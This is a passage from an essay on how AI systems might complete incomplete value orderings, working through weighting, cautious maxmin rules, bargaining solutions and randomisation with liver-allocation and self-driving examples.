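However, tuning a planner for reliability does not guarantee an order-preserving completion. Suppose two routes score the same on every term in the cost function, but one takes the car past bedrooms at three in the morning. If the target includes letting people sleep, the quieter route is better, yet the planner treats the two as tied. Engineers who want to use the no-complaint argument have to check that their cost function covers everything the target includes. Wang also mentions an argument that the real ethical issue in self-driving is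 how cars distribute risk during ordinary driving. Defenders of the permissive view can agree that the weights affect this distribution and that it matters a great deal, and still keep their view by denying that the target favours one permitted distribution over another.

### When picking seems wrong

Wang compares two decisions that leave a person without a preference. The first is between a holiday in Barcelona, which has Gaudí's architecture, and one in Lisbon, which is cheaper. The second comes from Jean-Paul Sartre, whose student had to decide whether to join the Free French forces against the Nazis or stay at home with his elderly mother. A small improvement to one option might not settle either decision. According to Wang, tossing a coin seems fine for the holiday but often seems unfitting in a case like the student's. Ruth Chang thinks there is something wrong with tossing a coin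 even for the holiday.

*Incommensurability and Agency* observes that people facing major choices typically keep deliberating after they have concluded that neither option is better. Someone looking for a house may be torn between a small place near work, a bigger one farther away and one that needs repairs. Even if they have to pick on the spot, they may keep thinking about the decision afterwards. If a gap always made picking acceptable, it would be hard to see why the stakes should matter.

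A defender can reply that high stakes call for deliberation only if deliberating can uncover a reason. Sartre's student might discover that a neighbour could look after his mother, or that the army would probably give him a desk job. Overlooking a fact like that would be far worse for him than overlooking a cheap flight to Barcelona would be for a tourist, so he should search for longer. But once he has nothing left to find, the importance of the decision doesn't help him make it, because the stakes are high on both sides. The house-hunter may still worry because they suspect they have overlooked something.

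This reply fits standard decision theory better than it fits people's experience. In *Difficult Choices*, Ullmann-Margalit (2007) argues that rational choice theory has no room for choices that are difficult in principle, because if the aim is to maximise some value, the only possible difficulty is working out which option does so. She says difficult choices typically involve serious consequences and a clash of values, and a person can face both with no calculation left to do.

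The reply also assumes that deliberation only uncovers reasons that were already there. But Wang believes that a student who decides to fight after deliberating has remade himself in a way that he wouldn't have by tossing a coin. Sen allows for something similar when he says that preferences may depend on how a choice comes about and who makes it. His example is a guest at a garden party who would be delighted if the host offered them the most comfortable chair, but wouldn't rush to take it.

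The no-complaint argument can accommodate this if we describe the options more fully. "Joining the Free French after deciding to" and "joining because a machine's score favored it" are then different options. If the student prefers the first and it is available, a system that brings about the second has chosen a dominated option, and he has a complaint under the original premises. The objection is therefore to a menu that lists only outcomes. An AI system using such a menu could formally satisfy the argument while taking away a decision the student wanted to make himself.

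This matters less for some decisions than for others. Ullmann-Margalit's essay on "opting" concerns irrevocable personal decisions that change what the person believes and wants, and she sets aside decisions that officials make on behalf of others. Nobody needs to shape who they are by choosing a liver allocation rule, although people may still want an accountable body to choose it. Wang points out that handing every hard choice in an automated car back to the driver would defeat the purpose of automation and could be dangerous. Ullmann-Margalit also suggests breaking a large decision into smaller, reversible steps, such as teaching abroad for a term before accepting a permanent post. If such a trial is possible, it should be considered as an option too, and it may be better than committing to either of the others.

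### When the same pick recurs

A person who picks afresh each time will probably take A on some occasions and B on others, but an agent with a fixed completion always makes the same choice from the same menu. With a weight of 0.6 on u₁, an agent that chooses from A, B and D a hundred times will take A every time. Each choice is permissible, but someone who cares about u₂ loses out all hundred times.

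Defenders can answer that a repeated policy is also an option, which the target can rank against other policies. Suppose people judge a run of choices by its average scores. Always taking A gives (60, 20), and alternating between A and B gives (40, 40). There is a gap between these policies, so always taking A is still permissible. If people also care about taking turns, they may prefer to alternate, and the scores for whole policies then have to include turn-taking.

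Comparing whole policies can also give a reason against a completion. Always taking D gives (35, 35), which is worse on both scores than alternating between A and B. An agent whose completion ranks D first therefore makes an acceptable choice on each occasion but ends up with a dominated policy. This can't happen with a weighting that gives both functions positive weight, provided that people judge runs by average scores and no choice affects later menus. An agent that picks the highest weighted score each time also gets the highest weighted total for the run, so no policy can dominate its own, because a dominating policy would have a higher total.

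The claim that any order-preserving completion will do is therefore true only of the options that the completion ranks. A designer who expects an agent to face the same menu many times should apply the completion to whole policies, as Bertsimas and colleagues did when comparing rules for allocating livers, or use a completion known to give good results over many choices. An agent that instead picks afresh each time, with no fixed ranking, risks swapping A+ for B and later B for A.

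### What the argument establishes

An agent that follows an order-preserving completion never reverses one of the target's comparisons or turns a strict preference into a tie. If its menu describes the options fully, it never chooses an option when a better one is available. But a completion is a ranking, and people may use it for more than making choices. Suppose a health official asks the system to list the liver rules from best to worst, and it puts A+ above B. The official will probably take this as advice that A+ is better, which the target doesn't support. The official asked for a comparison, so the system can't be defended as only picking. Critics who hold that no completion is neutral object to this added comparison even when the resulting choice is permissible.

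The argument also allows any method of choosing the completion. Suppose a company that flies organs around the country sets the weight on u₁, and B is the rule that requires the most flights. If the company chooses a weight of 0.3, B scores 48, against 35 for D and 33 for A+, so the system adopts B. Since B is undominated, the result is acceptable under the no-complaint argument, just as it would be if a public inquiry had chosen the same weight.

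## The view that every completion adds a value judgement

Suppose the organ-transport company that set the weight on u₁ at 0.3 explains that the system needed some number and this one worked. Critics of completion reply that this weight adds a value judgement. With it, the system ranks B above A+, so it treats 39 more points on u₂ as enough to make up for 41 fewer points on u₁. The target contains no such exchange rate. These critics argue that every completion adds judgements of this kind and that someone must be accountable for them.

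### The argument from symmetry

The target treats A and B alike. If we swap u₁ and u₂, A and B trade scores, and the standard for "better" stays the same because it treats both functions the same way. Any reason in the target for ranking A above B would therefore be an equally good reason for ranking B above A. A completion that ranks one of them higher must rely on something outside the target.

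Tying A and B keeps the symmetry. But as the small-improvement test showed, an order-preserving completion that ties them must also rank A+ above B, which the target doesn't do. If the ordering covered only A and B, a tie would add no strict preference, but it would still add the claim that they are equally good.

A completion can therefore be impartial without being neutral. Suppose we include an option B+, worth (21, 61), to match A+. Summing each option's two scores gives A+ and B+ 82 points each, and A and B 80 points each. This ranking favours neither function, at least while both keep their current units. But it puts A+ above B and B+ above A, and neither comparison is in the target.

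### A theorem about societies

Danan (2022), in *Partial Utilitarianism*, proves a more general result of this kind. He represents each person's preferences by a set of utility functions and looks for a rule that turns any group's preferences into one social ranking. The rule should meet five conditions:

- **Completeness:** the social ranking has no gaps.
- **Independence:** the social ranking satisfies the condition on lotteries from the theorem of Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok.
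- **Pareto indifference:** if every function of every person scores x and y equally, society ties them.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** society's ranking of x and y depends only on how people's functions score x and y.
- **Non-triviality:** the rule does not tie every pair in every society.

When everyone's preferences are complete, a weighted sum of their utilities can meet all five conditions. Danan proves that no rule can meet them all when preferences may be incomplete.

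The four options illustrate his proof. Suppose everyone's set contains u₁, u₂ and all the weightings between them. The difference between A and B then ranges from 40 points in A's favour to 40 points in B's favour. Swapping A and B leaves this range unchanged, so a complete rule that uses only these scores has to tie them. Danan's conditions imply that if society ties two options with a wide range of differences, it must also tie any two options whose differences fall inside that range. Every function puts A+ one point above A, which is inside the range, so society has to tie A+ with A. The same reasoning works for any pair if we start with a wide enough range, so the rule ties everything.

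A rule that always followed u₁ would avoid this. However, the functions' scores for A and B are mirror images, so the rule could distinguish u₁ from u₂ only by their scores for other options, which independence of irrelevant alternatives forbids. A designer who knows that u₁ measures averted deaths can drop that condition and deliberately favour u₁, but this is the kind of value judgement the critics have in mind.

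The theorem rules out a general method that meets all five conditions for every society, but it doesn't rule out completing a particular target. Danan notes that he, Gajdos and Tallon showed in 2015 that utilitarian aggregation is possible for a single fixed set of incomplete preferences. He suggests giving up either completeness or independence, or using an incomplete ranking first and a complete one only where the first doesn't compare the options.

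### Who counts as worst off

Different completions can also lead to very different policies. In the University of Antwerp working paper *Incomplete Preferences, Well-Being Measurement, and the Identification of the Worst-Off*, Burone and Decancq (2026) compare people who differ in income, health and social relations. They use "equivalent income", the income that, combined with perfect health and social relations, a person would find exactly as good as their current life.

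If someone's preferences have gaps, their equivalent income is an interval. Suppose a person would keep their current life rather than accept perfect health and social relations on €900 a month, would accept them on €2,100, and can't decide about amounts in between. Their interval runs from €900 to €2,100. Burone and Decancq require a measure of well-being to satisfy four axioms:

- **Bound invariance:** people with the same interval have the same well-being.
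- **Monotonicity in bounds:** if both of one person's bounds are at least as high as another's, so is that person's well-being.
- **α-balanced invariance:** for some fixed α between 0 and 1, well-being stays the same if the upper bound rises and the lower bound falls, provided that α times the rise equals 1 − α times the fall.
- **Normalization:** if the interval is a single amount, well-being equals that amount.

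They prove that only one family of measures satisfies these axioms:

well-being = (1 − α) × lower bound + α × upper bound.

The formula follows a rule that Leonid Hurwicz proposed in 1951 for decisions under ignorance. Suppose a second person has an equivalent income of exactly €1,200. The first person is worse off than the second if α is below 0.25 and better off if it is above. Neither person's preferences favour one value of α over another.

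The result depends mostly on the third axiom, which already assumes that the two bounds trade off at a constant rate. Without it, the geometric mean of the bounds would also qualify. Dropping the axiom therefore leaves more to decide, which supports the paper's claim that no choice is neutral. Even setting α at 0.5, which may look neutral, affects who counts as better off. It gives the first person €1,500, while the geometric mean gives about €1,375, so someone on €1,400 would be worse off than them with α at 0.5 and better off with the geometric mean.

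In February 2022, Burone and Decancq surveyed Dutch adults from a randomly drawn panel and analysed 2,050 responses. Each person chose between their own life and one with perfect health and social relations but less money, starting at half their income. Each choice halved the remaining range of incomes, for up to ten rounds. The process ended early if the person answered "I don't know", as 26% did. The table describes the worst-off tenth of respondents under each of three values of α, along with inequality in the whole sample. The Gini coefficient is zero when everyone is equally well off.

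| | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered "I don't know" | 65% | 32% | 20% |
| Average monthly income | €1,606 | €1,111 | €1,075 |
| Gini coefficient, whole sample | 39.8 | 35.7 | 34.6 |

Only 42% of the people in the bottom tenth at α = 0 were still there at α = 1 (one passage of the paper gives 45%), and about 11% had moved to the top tenth. Using the lower bound, which seems cautious, gives priority to people with wide intervals over people who are clearly badly off. About 88% of all pairs keep the same order whatever the value of α.

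The survey method probably exaggerates the effect. Anyone who answered "I don't know" in the first round got a lower bound of zero, however narrow their real interval was. About 5% of respondents did this, which is enough to fill around half of the bottom tenth at α = 0. People who found the questions unclear were also more likely to give this answer. Burone and Decancq point to longer response times as evidence of real difficulty, but leave open whether the difficulty comes from incommensurable values or from uncertainty.

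### No correct weights

The philosopher Isaiah Berlin gave a well-known reason to doubt that α, or the weight on u₁, has a correct value that nobody has found yet. In *The Pursuit of the Ideal*, he argues that values can clash between cultures, between two people or within one person, and that a clash doesn't mean some of the values are false. Bernard Williams, in *Conflicts of values* (2012), takes Berlin's view to imply that we can't conceive of removing every such conflict without losing something of value. *Normative Moral Pluralism for AI* (2025) notes that Berlin offered no method for settling these conflicts.

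*The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) applies the argument to AI. A content moderation system has to balance free expression, user safety, cultural sensitivity and accuracy, and engineers would normally give each a weight. Spizzirri takes Berlin's point to be that "there are no correct weights", so more research can't find them. He also doesn't think people could settle the matter by stating preferences about how to resolve conflicts, because those preferences would conflict too. In his view, keeping a set of undominated options only postpones the problem, because to act, the system still has to apply a weighting, choose arbitrarily or ask a human every time.

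Part of this is too strong, because two values can lack a common unit and still be comparable in most cases, and people's firm judgements can show that some weights are wrong. Suppose everyone agrees that A is better than an option worth (20, 25), because five more points on u₂ can't make up for losing 40 on u₁. Any weighting that respects this judgement must give u₁ more than a ninth of the weight. Further agreed comparisons would narrow the range, but if Berlin is right, they may never narrow it to a single weight, and the critics of completion need to claim only that.

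Spizzirri also says that a system that chooses arbitrarily can no longer be considered aligned with human values. Defenders of picking can answer with the no-complaint argument.

### Filling a gap in the law

Even if no weight is uniquely correct, a completion that adds one may still be faithful to the target. Suppose a statute gives each liver to the sickest patient "within a reasonable distance", and a judge rules that 500 miles is reasonable. She has added a number that the legislature never chose, but few people would call her ruling unfaithful to the statute, because she had to decide the case and her ruling is consistent with everything the legislature did decide. Defenders of the permissive view can say the same about a weight on u₁.

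Legal philosophers disagree about what judges do in such cases. H. L. A. Hart thought that the law sometimes doesn't settle a case and judges have to make new law, while Ronald Dworkin thought that legal principles, properly weighed, usually provide an answer. The analogy supports the permissive view only if Hart is right, because on Dworkin's view the law already had an answer, and 500 miles could be the wrong one.

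An addition becomes a distortion when someone presents it as part of the original. If the judge wrote that the legislature had chosen 500 miles, she would misrepresent the statute even though her ruling was permissible. A completed ranking makes this mistake easy because it doesn't mark which comparisons came from the weights. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) defends a similar standard for AI assistants, arguing that real conflicts between values should stay visible when people deliberate.

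### Who may fill the gap

The judge also has legal authority to fill the gap, and the people affected can read her reasons, appeal, or ask the legislature to change the law. Nobody gave the transport company that authority. The objection is that a company paid to fly organs effectively decided how many flights there would be, while patients had no chance to object. The weight of 0.3 isn't itself the problem, since a public inquiry might also have chosen it.

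*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) compares judges with the annotators who label an AI system's outputs as better or worse. Both must apply broad principles to unforeseen cases. But legal precedents develop one case at a time, which allows for review and correction, while a deployed model can repeat the annotators' choices across millions of conversations.

To measure how much annotators decide, Buyl and colleagues had GPT-4o judge which of two responses each of 21 principles favoured. In two public datasets, the principles conflicted in 15–20% of pairs, so annotators had to decide which response was better. In other pairs, at least one principle favoured a response and none opposed it, yet human annotators chose the other response 28.9% of the time in one dataset and 14.4% in the other. If annotators were meant to follow these principles, those choices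 reversed the principles' comparisons instead of adding to them. However, the datasets' creators hadn't used this list of principles, and GPT-4o may have misapplied some of them.

Developers need to know whose values they are serving before they can ask people to fill a gap. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 papers from 2016 to 2024. It classed 87% as using some form of utility maximisation, 79% as neither defining nor describing values, and 91% as not specifying whose values they meant. These are research papers, so the figures don't show what companies do with their products.

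Consulting the public gives people authority only if the result is at least partly binding. *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (2026) distinguishes advisory input from binding processes, and says pluralism includes authority over how to combine people's views, revise decisions and hear appeals. A binding vote still needs a rule for combining votes. Suppose three equally large groups want weights of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.95 on u₁. The median is 0.4, which selects B, but the mean is 0.55, which selects A+. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) objects that averaging preferences, which its users often call democratic, erases legitimate differences. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) adds that setting an AI system's target democratically faces impossibility results like Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting. So a vote can give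 the people affected a say in which judgement to add, but it can't make a completion neutral.

A developer who sets the weights should therefore separate the comparisons that people made from those that the weights added. For the liver rules, the developer could report that A+ ranks above A at every weight, but that B comes first if the weight on u₁ is below 0.4875 and A+ comes first if it is higher. The developer could also report who chose the weight of 0.3. Burone and Decancq suggest that policymakers could give priority to people who are worst off on both bounds, or could agree on a range for α, such as 0.25 to 0.5, and act only on rankings that hold throughout that range.

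People outside the company also need a way to challenge the weight and get it changed, preferably before the system has applied it thousands of times. Most numbers in a self-driving car's planner don't need this, because passengers won't care how the engineers chose them. Patients waiting for a liver would care, so an engineer who chooses 0.6 because it passed a reliability test has made a decision that the policymakers should have made.

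## Rules for completing an ordering: weighting, caution and chance

Policymakers who take back the choice of a weight from the engineers or the transport company still have to choose something. A general rule, backed by axioms that people can inspect, would be easier to defend than a number that happened to work. The main candidate rules add the utility functions together, judge each option by its worst score, or leave the decision to chance.

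### Adding the functions together

*Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism* (Karni and Weymark, 2024) builds on a theorem that John Harsanyi published in 1955 about a social observer who ranks lotteries on behalf of a group of people. We can apply the theorem to the four options by treating u₁ and u₂ as the utilities of two people. Suppose that both people and the observer satisfy the axioms of expected utility, that the two people's preferences can vary independently, and that the observer prefers one lottery to another whenever neither person ranks it lower and at least one ranks it higher. The observer must then rank lotteries by a weighted sum of u₁ and u₂, with both weights positive.

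The theorem starts from an observer whose ranking is already complete, so it gives the form of the completion but not the weights. The weights also depend on the units. If the observer counts u₁ and u₂ equally and we multiply u₁ by ten, we must divide its weight by ten to keep the same ranking. Keeping the weights equal would rank A above B instead of tying them, as we saw earlier.

Range normalisation removes this problem by rescaling each function to run from 0 for its worst outcome to 1 for its best before adding them. Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, derive this rule from weakened versions of Kenneth Arrow's axioms. On a menu of A, B and D, both functions run from 20 to 60. A gets 1 for u₁ and 0 for u₂, B gets the reverse, and D gets 0.375 for each. Multiplying u₁ by ten also multiplies its range by ten, so the totals don't change.

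They do change if we add a fourth option, E, worth (200, 0).

| Option | Total without E | Total with E |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.56 |
| B | 1 | 1 |
| D | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| E | – | 1 |

Adding E makes B beat A and tie with E, even though nobody has revised their view of A or B. E widens the range of u₁ from 40 points to 180, which shrinks A's lead on u₁ from 1 to 0.22. It widens the range of u₂ only from 40 to 60, so B keeps a lead of 0.67 on u₂. Adding A+ instead of E also breaks the original tie between A and B, since B then beats A by 1 to 0.98.

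Dhillon and Mertens quote Arrow's warning that comparisons of this kind must violate independence of irrelevant alternatives. To infer how strongly someone prefers A to B from their rankings alone, we have to look at how they rank A and B against other alternatives.

A designer could fix the range once, over every possible outcome, and use it for every menu, but someone would then have to decide which outcomes count as possible. If both functions run from 0 to 100, A and B tie, but if u₁ runs from 0 to 200, B wins by 0.7 to 0.5. A group that favours B could therefore make it win by insisting that the range include a rule that scores 200 on u₁, even if nobody intends to adopt that rule.

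Karni and Weymark justify range normalisation with an axiom of impartiality, which says that society should tie two lotteries if two people have opposite preferences of equal strength between them and everyone else is indifferent. They measure the strength of a preference in probabilities, by how far switching from one lottery to the other moves a person from their worst outcome towards their best. On the menu of A, B and D, a move from B to A takes u₁ from worst to best and u₂ from best to worst, so the axiom ties A and B. They describe this measure as a normative judgement that treats people as having equal capacities for well-being even if they don't.

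That judgement is easier to accept for people than for values. Applied to liver policy, it means that the difference between the best and worst rules on deaths matters as much as the difference between the best and worst on regional evenness. Few people would agree if the rules differed by thousands of deaths but hardly at all in evenness.

### Other ways to fix the scale

In his survey of these methods, excerpted in *comparing utilities*, Abram Demski adds that range normalisation rewards exaggeration. People who know that the rule will add up their scores can report 1 for everything they like and 0 for everything else. Owen Cotton-Barratt argued for rescaling each function to a variance of one, which penalises extreme reports because they have a high variance. According to Demski, this gives people no reason to misreport if they all agree on how likely each outcome is.

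But the method requires those probabilities, and it still depends on the menu. If A, B, D and E are equally likely, a point on u₂ counts slightly more than three times as much as a point on u₁, so B beats A again.

John Nash's solution to bargaining problems, which Demski also discusses, depends on neither the units nor the other options. It multiplies the sides' gains over a fallback, which is the outcome if they fail to agree. Suppose the fallback is the old liver rule, worth (10, 10). A gains 50 and 10, B gains 10 and 50, and D gains 25 and 25. The products are 500, 500 and 625, so D comes first. Multiplying u₁ by ten multiplies every product by ten, so their order doesn't change. E is not a candidate because it is worse than the fallback on u₂.

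The result depends on the fallback. With a fallback of (10, 10), D beats A+ by 625 to 561. With a fallback of (0, 0), A+ beats D by 1,281 to 1,225. The result also depends on whether the two sides can agree on a lottery, as Nash assumed. An even lottery over A and B would score 900 with the first fallback, beating both D and A+.

### Caution when forecasts disagree

The best-developed theory of cautious completion starts with the case where people agree about how good each outcome is but disagree about how likely it is. Here, let u₁ and u₂ be the number of deaths averted according to two different forecasts. A averts 60 deaths if the first forecast is right and 20 if the second is, while D averts 35 either way.

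Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2010), in *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, describe such a person with two rankings. A choice is objectively rational if she can convince others that she is right to make it, and subjectively rational if others can't convince her that she is wrong. The objective ranking can have gaps. It puts one option at least as high as another only if every admissible probability gives it at least as high an expected utility. The subjective ranking is complete, because she eventually has to decide. Two axioms connect them:

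- **Consistency:** if f is objectively at least as good as g, it is also subjectively at least as good.
- **Caution:** if an uncertain option g is not objectively at least as good as a certain option f, then f is subjectively at least as good as g.

Together, consistency and caution lead to the worst-case rule. A is not objectively at least as good as averting 21 deaths for certain, because the second forecast gives it only 20, so caution ranks the certain option at least as high as A. The same holds for any certain number above 20. But A is objectively at least as good as averting 20 deaths for certain, and consistency carries that comparison over to the subjective ranking. Given continuity, A must be worth exactly 20. Every other option is likewise worth its lowest expected utility. Gilboa and colleagues prove that, with standard conditions on each ranking, the two axioms hold exactly when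 a single utility function and a single set of probabilities produce the objective ranking by unanimity and the subjective ranking by the worst case.

The rule ranks D first among the four options, which no weighting does, so anyone who follows the rule must give up independence. Gilboa and colleagues defend giving it up with a pair of bets much like A and B. One pays 1 in the first of two states and nothing in the second, and the other does the reverse. Someone who knows nothing about the two states may judge the bets equal by symmetry. An even mixture of them pays a half in both states, which removes the uncertainty, so she can reasonably prefer it to either bet.

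A cautious completion is not always order-preserving, because consistency only requires preserving "at least as good as", not "better than". An option worth (20, 70) is better than B, but both score 20 under the worst-case rule. Comparing the second-worst scores when the worst ones tie would fix this.

Gilboa and colleagues accept that caution is an extreme requirement. Without it, the subjective ranking can use a smaller set of probabilities than the objective one. If the subjective ranking must also satisfy independence, the set shrinks to a single probability, which they recognise some people will find too arbitrary. A person could instead rank options by their worst case over a limited range of probabilities. Let w be the probability that the first forecast is right. If w can be anything from 0.4 to 0.6, A+ comes first with 37, A and B have 36 each, and D is last with 35. For a range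 centred on 0.5, D comes first only if the range extends beyond 0.35 to 0.65. Gilboa and colleagues compare deciding what counts as hard evidence to choosing a significance level for a statistical test.

Cerreia-Vioglio (2016), in *Objective rationality and uncertainty averse preferences*, weakens caution in a different way. Under the original axiom, an uncertain option can't beat any certain outcome that it fails to match objectively. The weaker axiom requires only that, for each certain outcome x, there is a certain outcome y, at least as good as x, that no uncertain option can beat if it fails to match x. This permits rules that add points to an option's score at less plausible probabilities and then take the lowest total. Suppose we add 16 points when w is 0 or 1, and steadily fewer towards the middle, with none at 0.5. A+ then scores 37 and D scores 35. If we add only 10 points at the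 ends, A+ scores 31 and D wins. The axiom allows either adjustment, so it doesn't determine which option wins.

Caution can also lead someone to abandon a plan when new information arrives. Faro and Lefort (2019), in *Dynamic objective and subjective rationality*, study a person who updates every admissible probability by Bayes' rule and then applies the worst case. For example, an urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the rest are black or yellow in unknown proportions. She can bet on "red or yellow" or on "black or yellow". She takes the second bet because it wins with a probability of two thirds, while the first might have a chance of only one third. Someone then draws a ball and tells her that it isn't yellow. Her bet now wins only on black, and there may be no black balls, whereas red has a chance of at least one third. She wants to switch, even though both bets would have paid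 the same on yellow. Faro and Lefort accept such reversals and require consistency over time only from the objective ranking.

### Caution when values conflict

Let u₁ again measure averted deaths, and let u₂ measure regional evenness. *Maxmin under risk* (Maccheroni 2002) gives conditions under which someone ranks lotteries by their lowest expected utility across a set of utility functions. Maccheroni has in mind a conservative person who is unsure how valuable the outcomes are and acts on the worst evaluation. The table applies this rule to the four options, before and after we multiply u₁ by ten.

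| Option | Lower of u₁ and u₂ | Lower of 10u₁ and u₂ |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 20 |
| A+ | 21 | 21 |
| B | 20 | 60 |
| D | 35 | 35 |

D wins in the original units and B wins in the new ones, though both pairs of functions represent the same ordering. After the rescaling, every option's lower score is its score on u₂, so the rule ignores deaths and simply maximises evenness, even if an official says the system "plays safe".

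Gilboa and colleagues avoid this by using one utility function to score the outcomes under every forecast. Multiplying that function by ten multiplies both columns by ten, so the lowest score stays in the same place. They can use a single function because they assume that the person objectively ranks all certain outcomes and is unsure only about probabilities. That assumption fails when values conflict. A and B would remain unranked even if everyone knew exactly what each liver rule would do.

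*Cautious Expected Utility and the Certainty Effect* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva, 2015) allows several utility functions but restricts outcomes to amounts of money. Each function gives a lottery a certainty equivalent, the sure amount whose utility equals the lottery's expected utility. A cautious person values the lottery at the smallest of these amounts. In the paper's example, someone thinks an even chance of $10,000 or nothing could be worth between $3,500 and $4,500 to her, so she pays at most $3,500 for it.

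An even chance of $100 or nothing shows why units no longer matter. If one utility function is the square root of the amount, the gamble has an expected utility of 5, which matches a sure $25. If the other is the amount itself, the expected utility is 50, which matches a sure $50. The cautious value is the lower of the two sure amounts, $25. Multiplying the first function by 20 raises its expected utility to 100, but the gamble still matches a sure $25. Under Maccheroni's rule, the same change would move the lowest expected utility from the first function to the second.

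Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues define a cautious completion as a complete ranking that extends the original and ranks a sure amount above a lottery unless the original ranks the lottery at least as high. They prove that if the original ranking satisfies independence, a continuity condition and the principle that more money is better, it has exactly one such completion, which values each lottery by its smallest certainty equivalent. The lower bound of equivalent income, which Burone and Decancq obtain by setting α to 0, is cautious in a similar way.

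The rule favours certainty, because every utility function gives a sure $3,000 a certainty equivalent of $3,000. This fits an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky in which 80% of 95 people preferred a certain 3,000 to an 80% chance of 4,000. When both chances were a quarter as large, 65% preferred the chance of 4,000. Independence requires the same choice both times, but Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues reproduce the switch with only two utility functions. Economists have also used caution to explain the endowment effect, people's reluctance to give up what they own. People's caution in their own choices doesn't show that an official or an AI system should be cautious on their behalf.

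Money gives people who care about it a ready-made ladder of benchmarks. Liver policies have no equivalent, but a designer could make one from benchmark rules worth (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3) and so on. A matches rung 60 on deaths and rung 20 on evenness, so its cautious value is rung 20. D matches rung 35 on both and wins. Multiplying u₁ by ten makes no difference, because the benchmarks' u₁ scores are multiplied by ten too. However, the designer could instead use benchmarks worth (1, 3), (2, 6), (3, 9) and so on. B then matches rung 20 on both functions and wins, while D's cautious value falls below rung 12. A target that contains only deaths and evenness ranks the rungs within either ladder, but it gives no reason to choose one ladder over the other.

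Range normalisation can provide the common scale, and Karni and Weymark note that Yves Sprumont gave axioms for a worst-first rule of this kind. But the result then depends again on which options are on the menu. With A, B and D available, the worst normalised score is 0.375 for D and 0 for the others, so D wins. If we add E and recalculate the ranges, A wins with 0.22 and D drops to 0.08.

### Leaving the choice to chance

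People sometimes want to leave a choice to chance. *Ranges of Randomization* gives the example of choosing between a sure sum and an even chance of $20 or nothing. For some sums, a person may prefer a random draw between the two options to either one. Researchers have proposed incomplete preferences as one explanation among others. An AI system could imitate this behaviour by tossing a coin whenever its ordering doesn't rank two options, or by drawing one weighting at random and keeping it.

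Tossing a coin can leave the system with a worse option than it started with. Suppose it holds A+, is offered B in exchange, and accepts if the coin lands heads. If it then holds B and is offered A, it tosses again, so it has a one in four chance overall of ending with A, which is worse than A+. The trader can then sell it A+ for a small fee and start over. *Randomization vs. Selection* (Danan 2010) shows that systematically randomising between options a person can't compare may lose money through a chain of decisions, and that deliberately selecting one of the options avoids the loss. Randomising between equally good options doesn't carry this risk. If A and B were equally good, A+ would be better than B, and the system would refuse the first exchange.

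A system that draws one weighting and keeps it is also safe. If it draws 0.3 for u₁, it exchanges A+ (33 points) for B (48) and then refuses A (32). If it draws 0.6, it keeps A+. Every exchange must raise or maintain the same total, so no series of exchanges can take it from A+ to A. But if a health service runs several copies of the system, they need to share the draw. Otherwise one copy could draw 0.3 and exchange A+ for B, and another could draw 0.6 and exchange B for A.

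We still have to choose the odds for the draw. If every weight from 0 to 1 is equally likely, A+ wins about 51% of the time and B about 49%. If we then multiply u₁ by ten, A+'s chance rises to about 91%. Drawing one of the 12 tie-free rankings with equal probability avoids this dependence on units, and gives A+ a 50% chance, B 25% and D 25%. But if we add a near-copy of B worth (21, 59), the chance that either B or its copy wins rises to 40%, so anyone who can add options can influence the odds.

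The main reason to accept a lottery is fairness. Suppose one group of patients wants A+, another wants B, and neither has a stronger claim. Choosing A+ gives the second group nothing, whereas a lottery gives both groups a chance. A public draw also keeps the transport company from choosing the winner. A weighted sum can't reflect this advantage, because if it gives two options the same score, it gives every lottery over them that score too.

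The worst-case rule can also favour a lottery, though for a different reason. It ranks a fair coin toss between A and B, worth (40, 40), above D. But if the coin lands on B, the lower score falls to 20 and the rule ranks D above B. A cautious agent therefore has to commit to accepting the result before it tosses the coin.

Fairness supports equal chances only when the claims are equal, and a gap in the ordering doesn't show that they are. The fairness argument fits a conflict between groups of patients better than a conflict between two values that the same people hold. A single draw can also be hard on the losers if the system uses the resulting weight for years. Policymakers could instead plan a rotation between A+ and B in advance and treat it as one policy. This would share out the results without letting later choices undo earlier ones.

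### Where the added judgement ends up

These rules replace a long list of added comparisons with a few inputs that people can examine, such as a range, a fallback, a yardstick or a set of odds. A patients' group may have no opinion on whether a weight should be 0.3 or 0.6, but it can object that the range includes a rule nobody would adopt, or that a "cautious" system is cautious only about evenness. The axioms also make disagreements easier to locate, because someone who wants D has to reject independence, while someone who finds D too timid can reject caution.

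Some of these inputs may already belong to the target. If policymakers want their officials to guard against the worst result, and can say which results on deaths and evenness are equally bad, the worst-case rule follows values they already hold, and their ordering was less incomplete than it seemed. A target made up only of u₁ and u₂ contains none of these inputs, so whoever supplies them adds a value judgement.

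## The view that an agent can act without completing its ordering

Policymakers have to supply a range, a fallback or a yardstick only if the AI system must rank every pair of options. Some philosophers and computer scientists think it doesn't have to. On their view, an agent can keep the whole set of utility functions, use it to discard the options the target rules out, and choose one of the rest without ranking them.

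An agent needs a choice function, which takes a menu and returns the options the agent may choose. Maximising a single score is one way to get a choice function, but Benavoli and colleagues describe others that use several utilities at once. An agent that keeps the set of utilities can also report where its ordering is incomplete. If a health official asks it to list the liver rules from best to worst, it can reply that A+ is better than A and that neither A+ nor B is better than the other. Units also matter less, because multiplying u₁ by ten doesn't change whether one option scores at least as high as another on both functions.

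### Two choice rules

Maximality allows any undominated option. The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed a stricter rule, E-admissibility, which allows an option only if it is best under at least one function in a convex set, meaning a set that contains every weighted average of its members. Here the set is all weighted averages of u₁ and u₂. The table shows which options each rule allows when all four are available.

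| Option | Undominated? | Best under some weighting? |
|---|---|---|
| A | No | No |
| A+ | Yes | Yes, if u₁ gets at least 0.4875 of the weight |
| B | Yes | Yes, if u₁ gets at most 0.4875 of the weight |
| D | Yes | No |

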